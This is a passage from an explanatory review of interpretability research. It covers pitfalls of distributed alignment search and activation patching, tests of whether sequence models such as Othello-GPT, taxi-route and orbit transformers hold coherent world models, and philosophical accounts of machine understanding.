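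Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make GPT-2 XL complete facts wrongly, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such training may only produce a direction that returns the source's answer. This is a fair criticism of the facts experiment, but not of the one with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

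Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where everything that earlier components have added at that position passes through the patch. They also recommend identifying which components write to the direction it finds and which read from it. In GPT-2, the heads already known to supply the name's position wrote to the residual-stream direction.

### Activations the model never produces

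The patch to the toy network gives h₂ a value it never has on any input. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that even a patch made entirely of natural values can create an unnatural state. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that some patches of this kind leave the natural range unless the activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates (or, for non-convex shapes, a similar grid-like product).

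Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods in Llama-based models: adding the difference between two average activations, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three produced activations whose distribution differed measurably from that of the model's natural activations. They don't estimate how often this happens across published studies, and they stress that a difference alone doesn't make a result wrong.

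An intervention that produces an unusual activation is harmless for many purposes if later layers don't use the unusual part. For example, if they use only the sign of a number, changing the number from 3 to 5 doesn't affect the output, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the model's other values.

The harmful case is an activation that makes the model use a different mechanism. One of Grant and colleagues' examples is a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One of its neurons computes

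ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs from class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while those from class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron is silent for all four. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron's output is

0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

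This edit makes the network answer A, although the two neurons that normally signal A stay inactive. It produces the right answer but provides no evidence about how the network recognises class A.

An unnatural state can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same edit still produces A when a context signal is 0, but produces a third class, C, when the signal is 0.9. The unedited network would not output C at that value. A test run only with the signal at 0 would miss the error.

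To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS's training objective. The term pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states in which the variables have the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter model, this made the patched states more natural without reducing IIA. In a small artificial task, the learned directions also transferred better to new classes. But they note that smaller departures from the natural range only reduce the risk of activating a hidden pathway and don't eliminate that risk.

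### Detecting the harmful cases

The distance between a patched activation and natural ones doesn't show whether the patch worked through the wrong mechanism. To test detectors of such patches, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the models' ordinary behaviour. If a patch produces the intended answer only when the planted pathway is on, the researchers know it worked through the wrong mechanism.

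The study used about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Each detector's score is how often it rated a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.20 and 0.62. Both scored below 0.5 for "he" and "she" in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change.

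Their own detector reruns the model with the patch while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on normal inputs with the same answer. If much of the support for the answer disappears, the patch probably relied on unusual neuron activity.

| Type of planted pathway | Score of this detector |
|---|---|
| Drives individual neurons outside their normal range | 0.82–1.00 |
| Keeps every neuron in range, GPT-2 | 0.54 and 0.94 on the two tasks |
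| Keeps every neuron in range, larger models | 0.39–0.70 |

The pathways in the last two rows produce values that are normal individually but unusual in combination. A variant of the detector that also checks combinations reached 0.73–0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but remained near chance on "he" and "she" in GPT-2 and Qwen. No detector yet works reliably in these cases.

DAS often used the planted pathways. On "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes depended mostly on them when they were of the easily detected type. On verb agreement, the share ranged from at most 7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model, along with the 32 main directions in which activations vary. With the easily detected pathways, DAS still succeeded in 8–26% of the "he" and "she" cases, mostly by using those pathways.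 A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism if an easier hidden route exists.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the planted pathways' share of DAS successes on "he" and "she" from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only slightly.

Results from unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successes with the usual methods, including DAS, relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was restricted DAS in Qwen. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction and the usual DAS direction, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons. But this check can miss successes that use the wrong mechanism. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of those that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations.

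### When a part has more effect than the whole

Another warning sign is when a learned part of an activation affects the output more than the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating information in language models, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz show why such results don't imply that DAS isolates a variable more cleanly, although researchers have read them that way.

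Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state. Let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate. A patch along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by d(d·Δ), so its effect is approximately

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The approximation treats the rest of the network as linear over the size of the change, which is what "to first order" means. If d₁ to dₙ are perpendicular and cover the whole space, their separate movements add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

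e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ) = w·Δ

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a negative total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1):

| Patch | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Along (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

Changing the input moves only the first coordinate. The patch in the second row also moves the second coordinate, which raises the output further. The remainder, in the third row, moves the second coordinate back. The 0.21 excess comes from a change that neither input would produce, so it isn't evidence that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

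An optimiser will find such directions if its objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error that is lowest when the patch has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They tested both objectives on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, starting from the same random directions. They first patched the state just before the output, where patching the whole state is equivalent to replacing the prompt.

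With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. Changing only the objective, to squared error, typically brought DAS within about 3% of the full effect.

Whole-state patching might also look weak because it copies other features that push the answer the other way. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. DAS with cross-entropy still had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 84 cases.

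Earlier in the network, a single location usually produces only part of the full effect. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error didn't help much there when the target was the full effect of the prompt. The learned effect did stay close to the target when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same location.

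They recommend the following check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. If it is larger when combined with a patch to another region in the same layer, count what the location adds to that combination.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. Attribute anything above 1 to the training objective, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the location.
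3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect there, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.
4. Repeat the learned patch with the attention patterns held at their values from the base run, to see whether the effect comes from a change in attention.

In one set of movie reviews, DAS at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 0.86 of the full effect. Patching the whole state there produced only 0.10, and holding attention fixed reduced DAS's effect to 0.09. Most of DAS's effect at this word therefore came from later layers attending to it more than they normally would.

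The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is correct. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the check would not flag it. The check would flag the residual-stream direction that they consider genuine, because its effect is larger than the whole state's (140.7% against 123.6%). An excess is a reason to discount the extra effect, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

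### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation before swapping part of it. More complicated transformations might help if a model stores information nonlinearly. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such transformations can match any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

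To see how, suppose someone claims that a network does column addition. The network's activation is different for every pair of numbers, but otherwise it may be completely disorganised. A flexible enough map could work as follows:

1. Identify the two numbers from the activation.
2. Work out the digits and carries that column addition would use, and put each in its own slot.
3. After the experimenter swaps a slot, convert the result back into an activation that makes the network give the answer column addition predicts.

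Every swap would then succeed, even though the map does the addition and the network may never compute a carry. This mainly requires that different inputs give different activations, which makes step 1 possible, and that the later layers can produce every output, which makes step 3 possible.

Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach 100% IIA on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights. They also matched the task's algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the required map may still be informative about the network even when the score isn't.

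Philosophers have long faced a similar problem. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, then almost any object can count as running almost any program. They usually reply by restricting the mapping, for example by requiring separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this reply using causal models and applies it to neural networks.

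One example involves a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. It computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then outputs whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. A second circuit computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is already the final answer. It has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches, but D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when that pair matches. Using this fact to relabel the second circuit's states turns it into the first circuit.

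The two circuits are equivalent if every reversible relabelling is acceptable, but different if each variable must have its own component. A rotation could not perform this relabelling either, because checking whether two values are equal is not a linear operation. The claim "this network computes B₂" has content only if the allowed relabellings are restricted.

Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to linear maps. But some information may be encoded nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. DAS's success on very wide random networks showed that linear maps can mislead too. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging such questions by generalisation and prediction. A researcher could choose the type of map in advance, test the fitted map on inputs unlike those used to fit it, and run the same search on a network with random weights.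 If the random network scores as well, the score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

### Why a failed intervention is weak evidence

Interventions can also fail when the hypothesis is right. A second copy of the information may hide the effect of changing the first, and backup components may take over from an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that self-repair can make patching miss components that matter. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a backup adds 2 once that head is ablated, the logit falls by only 1, and the head looks a third as important as it is.

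Information can also be spread too widely for a small patch to move it. Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 for information about the repeated name's position. When they trained DAS on each head separately, IIA was always 0%. It was below 20% for the two most important heads together, but about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them carries the position.

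These possibilities limit what one can conclude from failures such as Dalton's carry swaps. A negative result is stronger evidence if the same method succeeds on a variable that researchers already know is there. Researchers can also patch the whole state at the same location. If that changes the output as predicted and a learned patch doesn't, the information is probably there and the learned method has missed it or looked for the wrong variable. If neither works, the next step is to patch several locations together, since another copy may be supplying the information. Self-repair also complicates the detectors for harmful patches. Liu and Chen warn that later layers may react when their method holds neurons in range, so the change in the output may not show how much the answer depended on those neurons.

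### Which earlier results are most exposed

These objections apply most directly to the DAS results, because DAS trains on the same kind of outcome that later counts as success. Those results include the comparisons of object pairs, the word relations in BERT and the addition state in Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment in the Llama study, Feucht and colleagues also enlarged the number circles to ten times their natural size, which adds the problem of unnatural activations. But their account also has support that doesn't depend on DAS, because zeroing the 28 neurons they identified badly damaged addition.

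The gradient edits in Othello, and the edits along probe directions in Othello and chess, are less likely to inflate the effect, because their probes are trained to recognise the board and are not rewarded for a larger change in the predicted moves. Choosing the strength of each edit by its result, as Lee and colleagues did, brings back some of that problem. Unnatural activations are a more serious worry, especially for boards that no game can reach, which have no natural activations to compare against. But those edits had to produce a whole set of legal moves for each of about 1,000 boards, and a hidden pathway is much less likely to do that by accident than to switch the answer between "he" and "she".

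Edits that use averages or large changes, such as Yan's digit edits and Karvonen's skill vector, carry a similar risk. In the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of feature activations. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments in the companion study multiplied feature values by as much as 15. Such changes can show that a feature is able to affect the output, but they are weaker evidence about what it normally contributes.

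The number helix in GPT-J does better on the whole-state check, which compares its effect with that of the true activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the model's activations, not to its answers. The helix had the larger effect on only one of their six tasks, by a small margin.

Experiments that copy real activations and have no trained components are the least likely to mislead. They include Li, Guo and Andreas's tests of how models combine rearrangements, and most of Jenner and colleagues' tests of look-ahead in chess. Even these can put the model in an unnatural state, because part of the state comes from one input and the rest from another. Liu and Chen found no whole-state patch in an unmodified model that succeeded by driving neurons far outside their normal range, but their check would have missed most unusual combinations of activations.

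## Whether an editable internal state amounts to a world model

If an edit to Othello-GPT's internal board worked exactly as described, with no hidden pathway and no harmful side effects, it would show that the network represents the current board and uses it to predict the next move. People who say that a network has a world model often mean more than this, such as that it also has the right rules for how one board turns into the next, or that it understands Othello. These claims need separate evidence. Cao and colleagues, for example, stress that a world model is dynamic, so decoding board states does not show how well a network follows the rules that connect them.

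A single edit is weak evidence about those rules, because it changes one board and tests only the next prediction. Zhang and Li's transplants in recurrent networks gave stronger evidence, because later predictions showed that the networks also updated the transplanted state correctly. This is harder to test in a transformer, which can recompute the board from the moves at every step. Researchers have therefore tested transformers' rules mostly by comparing their predictions after different histories.

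### Comparing whole continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Othello is one, since each legal move leads from one position to exactly one other. By the paper's definition, a model has recovered such a world if the sequences it can produce after any history are exactly those that the rules allow.

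A model that allowed every legal next move and no illegal one after every possible history would also get all longer sequences right. But a model can come very close to this standard without tracking anything. In one version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the whole board is full. A move is illegal only when its column is full, so a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

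Telling two states apart may require looking many moves ahead. If a column has room for ten more discs on one board and eleven on another, the difference appears only with the eleventh disc. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare long continuations.

The compression test uses two histories that end in the same state, so the same continuations should be legal after both. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects even one.

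Their distinction test uses two histories that end in different states. It looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after one history but not after the other:

recall = real differences that the model respects / all real differences

precision = differences the model makes that are real / all differences the model makes

Because a neural network gives every token a nonzero probability, a token counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%. Balogh and Jelasity designed their chess adversary partly to avoid such a threshold.

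### A street map of Manhattan

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

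The networks were good at finding their way between new pairs of places. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes could also read the current intersection from their activations. The two new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
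|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it failed about half the time on the compression test, which checks whether it treats two routes to the same state alike. It scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

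The compression test is strict. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 50 turns and the network wrongly rejects one turn in 2,000, at random. It would get all 1,500 turns right, and so pass, only 47% of the time. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from a seriously wrong map or from a good map with occasional random errors.

To distinguish these possibilities, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when the real ones could not account for a route. The random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and mislabelled turns in some of them, so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

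The control makes random errors a less likely explanation, but it matches only the number of bad routes, not the number of errors in each. A network that made several random errors per bad route would still produce a worse map than the control.

The detour experiment gives more direct evidence that the problem matters. At each turn, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with another legal direction, always leaving a possible route to the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid when they chose the replacements at random:

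| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The networks trained on shortest routes mostly couldn't find another way after a detour, although someone with a correct map could. A probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations, but encoding it didn't help the networks much once they left familiar routes.

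### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two original Othello networks:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 1% detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |

Without detours, both networks produced only legal games. When 1% of moves are detours, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Illegal moves occurred in 34% of the championship network's games, so they must have occurred in roughly three quarters of its games with a detour.

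For the network trained on random games, the editing experiments and these tests give consistent results. The network uses its internal board representation, and it treats different move sequences that lead to the same position almost identically. The compression test used only positions that occurred in at least two of 1,000 random games, so most were probably opening positions. But the sampled continuations ran to the end of the game, so the test also covered later moves.

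The championship network's compression score of zero is harder to interpret. A good predictor of human moves may give a legal but terrible move less than 1% probability. It may also give that move a higher probability after a history that suggests weak players, just as Karvonen's chess networks estimated players' skill from earlier moves. So a network could fail the compression test even if its internal board were perfect. This doesn't explain the detour results, in which the network played illegal moves.

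These failures may come from the training data rather than from next-token prediction itself. The two Othello networks support this explanation, since the same training method produced one coherent model and one incoherent one. Random games reach the same board in many different ways and include strange positions, both of which are much rarer in championship games. The championship dataset was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of data or the amount made the difference.

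The taxi model trained on routes with simulated traffic was much larger than the one trained on plain shortest routes and had about ten times as many training sequences. It did no better on compression and only slightly better on distinction. More data of the same narrow kind was apparently not enough to improve either measure much.

This is a reason for caution about language models. People mostly write about plausible situations, so ordinary text probably resembles championship games more than random ones. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. The tests used models available in 2024, and some failures may have been reasoning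 errors on individual prompts.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. Many rules usually fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them over others. A model that has learned Othello should prefer rules that depend on the board. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

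1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 move lists, labelled according to the boards they lead to.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other move lists.
4. Repeat this with 100 random labellings.

Two move lists that lead to the same board should always get the same label, while lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. This gives two scores:

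respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The best-known experiment concerns planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits from 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

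F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's force predictions for our own solar system were poor, although it had received 1% of the true values as examples.

They next fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The task was feasible, because the program recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar examples.

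Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas may differ because no short formula fits the predictions well. Such a poor fit would still be evidence against the network generalising by Newton's law.

The results for Othello are mixed. A transformer pretrained to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board, no better than the 0.71 of an identical network without pretraining, and it did worse at distinguishing boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. But on the more natural task of judging whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without pretraining.

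Random labels are an odd test of whether a network distinguishes boards. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that represents each square separately will tend to give similar boards similar labels. It can therefore score low on this measure even if it has a detailed internal board. The score of 0.70 for respecting the board is harder to reconcile with such a board, because identical boards should get identical labels under any labelling.

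The networks were also more likely to treat two different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some discs wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This fits the hypothesis of Brodjian and colleagues that a network keeps only as much of the history as prediction requires.

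### What fine-tuning measures

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it can destroy the knowledge researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. The table shows how closely each method's output tracked the true force in 50 sets of orbits outside the training range:

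| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the network encoded speed and distance less well, while its encoding of mass was unchanged. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning can also overstate what the original network encoded. In a supernova simulation that their models predicted badly, probes on the unchanged networks found almost nothing, but full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, apparently because the network learned the answer from the new examples.

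The 0.91 result is good evidence that the original orbit network contained information about force, but not that the network used it to predict orbits. The obvious next experiment is to change the encoded force and check whether the predicted position moves by the amount Newton's law requires.

Internò and colleagues ask what information the network contains, while Vafa and colleagues ask whether it will use the right information when it learns something new. These questions are partly different, so a model can pass one test and fail the other. In a small additional experiment, Vafa's team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without identifying the values as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor. Their training text contained plenty about gravity, so the failure is better evidence that they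 didn't apply that knowledge than that they lacked it.

### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too inaccurate for calculating distances and forces.

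They trained new networks on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What a linear probe could read then depended on how many earlier positions the network had access to:

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Parameters of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, and it predicted orbits more accurately than the network with two. A network can therefore lack Newton's law because it has a different model that works well for the same data. The ellipse would no longer fit if a passing star disturbed the orbit, but Newton's law would still apply.

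This evidence comes from probes too, and force is unusually easy to decode here. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, is therefore approximately a weighted sum of the two input positions and the correct prediction. A linear probe can read the force from any network that predicts well and keeps both inputs in its activations, however it makes its predictions. An edit would again be more informative, because changing the encoded force should change the planet's predicted path in a Newtonian network, while changing the encoded ellipse should do so in a Keplerian one.

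### When a partial model is still a model

The 2024 study's definition of recovery requires every continuation to be right. By that standard, a person who occasionally forgets a rule of chess has not recovered chess. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues instead that understanding comes in degrees. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the target and supports good predictions. Pure memorisation doesn't qualify, because it doesn't compress those regularities into anything simpler.

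Freeborn suggests that deep learning systems often have a "fractured" understanding, made of many pieces that work locally instead of a few general principles. Othello-GPT seems to fit this description, since each rule it uses to work out colours can be wrong. So do the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, which are reliable until they are forced off those routes.

The claim that a network has a "partial model" is useful only if it specifies in advance where the model should work. Otherwise, it could be used to explain away any failure. For the taxi networks, one could predict that errors will be rare on streets common in the training routes and frequent elsewhere, then test this with detours in both kinds of area.

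Millière and Buckner (2024) draw a related distinction between performance and competence in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. A model may do well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, but it may also have the ability and make mistakes for other reasons. They add that attributing mistakes to other reasons requires independent evidence. The map with random mislabelled turns tested that explanation for the taxi networks, and the result counted against it, though not decisively.

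### From a represented state to understanding

The Othello edits meet Millière and Buckner's requirement that a network use the information a probe decodes. A network can represent information in this sense even if its rules are unreliable, and such representation does not show whether the network understands why a move is good.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a more ambitious proposal. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds:

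- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, such as descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects facts about things and keeps track of how they change.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them.

On this scheme, Othello-GPT's board is evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, and the modular-addition network is a good candidate for principled understanding in its tiny domain. The case for principled understanding is much weaker for Othello-GPT, because a patchwork of rules produces its board. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures, because they think sophisticated mechanisms coexist with simple heuristics in a single model.

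Whether a mechanism counts as understanding depends on the definition of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires the ability to explain, or conscious experience, can accept every experimental result and still reject the conclusion. Even for someone who accepts the definition, the evidence varies in strength. The evidence cited for conceptual understanding includes an experiment that held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, after which the model described itself as the bridge. Such a large change is weak evidence about what the feature does at normal strength. A better test would swap features between two landmarks at natural values, then check the model's answers to a range of questions about location and appearance.

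*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses case studies from the philosophy of science to question whether world models capture human-level understanding. It suggests that a model of states and transitions may leave out what makes an explanation illuminating. In Othello, for example, a complete list of positions and legal moves would predict every possible game, but a player also knows that a disc in a corner is permanently safe, because no line can pass through the corner and trap it. This follows from the rules, but someone can know the rules without noticing it or using it to explain a move.

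They acknowledge that the cases reflect particular views of understanding, not a universal definition. Their argument limits what we can conclude from a world model, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that one exists. To show explanatory understanding, researchers would need to find a representation of something like "this disc is safe", show that the network uses it across many positions, and check that it changes correctly when the rules change. Someone who requires explicit explanations would also need the network to give one that matches this mechanism. A correct explanation can describe a method the model didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it explained its own addition.

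### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks what follows if a network's representation is meaningful, affects its output and supports new inferences. In one example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can answer every question about the map, including questions nobody has asked before. When both receive reports describing all the connections in a new area, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference.

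Learning from a description is also different from learning from examples. A system might be able to apply any new rule stated in full, yet be unable to work out the same rule from labelled cases. A system that can learn from cases someone else has chosen may still be bad at choosing its own informative ones.

Wu applies this to a claim by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and connected that conclusion to a qualified form of understanding. Wu accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a board representation and uses it to predict moves. If that is what "world model" means, the claim holds for this network. It doesn't follow that the finished network could learn another game from examples, because the training process that produced the representation is a different system with different abilities.

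Wu's argument shows only that one ability doesn't guarantee another, so it gives no reason to think that any particular network lacks the second. Another problem, which Wu does not stress, is that Ng's term "LLMs" covers far more than a small network trained on Othello moves. In models trained on ordinary text, Tang and colleagues found no complete record of seven boxes and their contents where they looked for one. To support the general claim, researchers would have to find an editable state in pretrained language models and show that editing it has the right consequences through several later events.

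Testing whether a network can acquire a new world model would require a different experiment. Researchers could train a network on many variants of Othello, then give it a few complete games from a variant that was not in its training data, without stating the rules. If it then predicted legal moves, they could edit its internal representation of the board in positions where the new rules and the familiar ones allow different moves. MetaOthello comes close, but its networks were trained on every variant used to test them.
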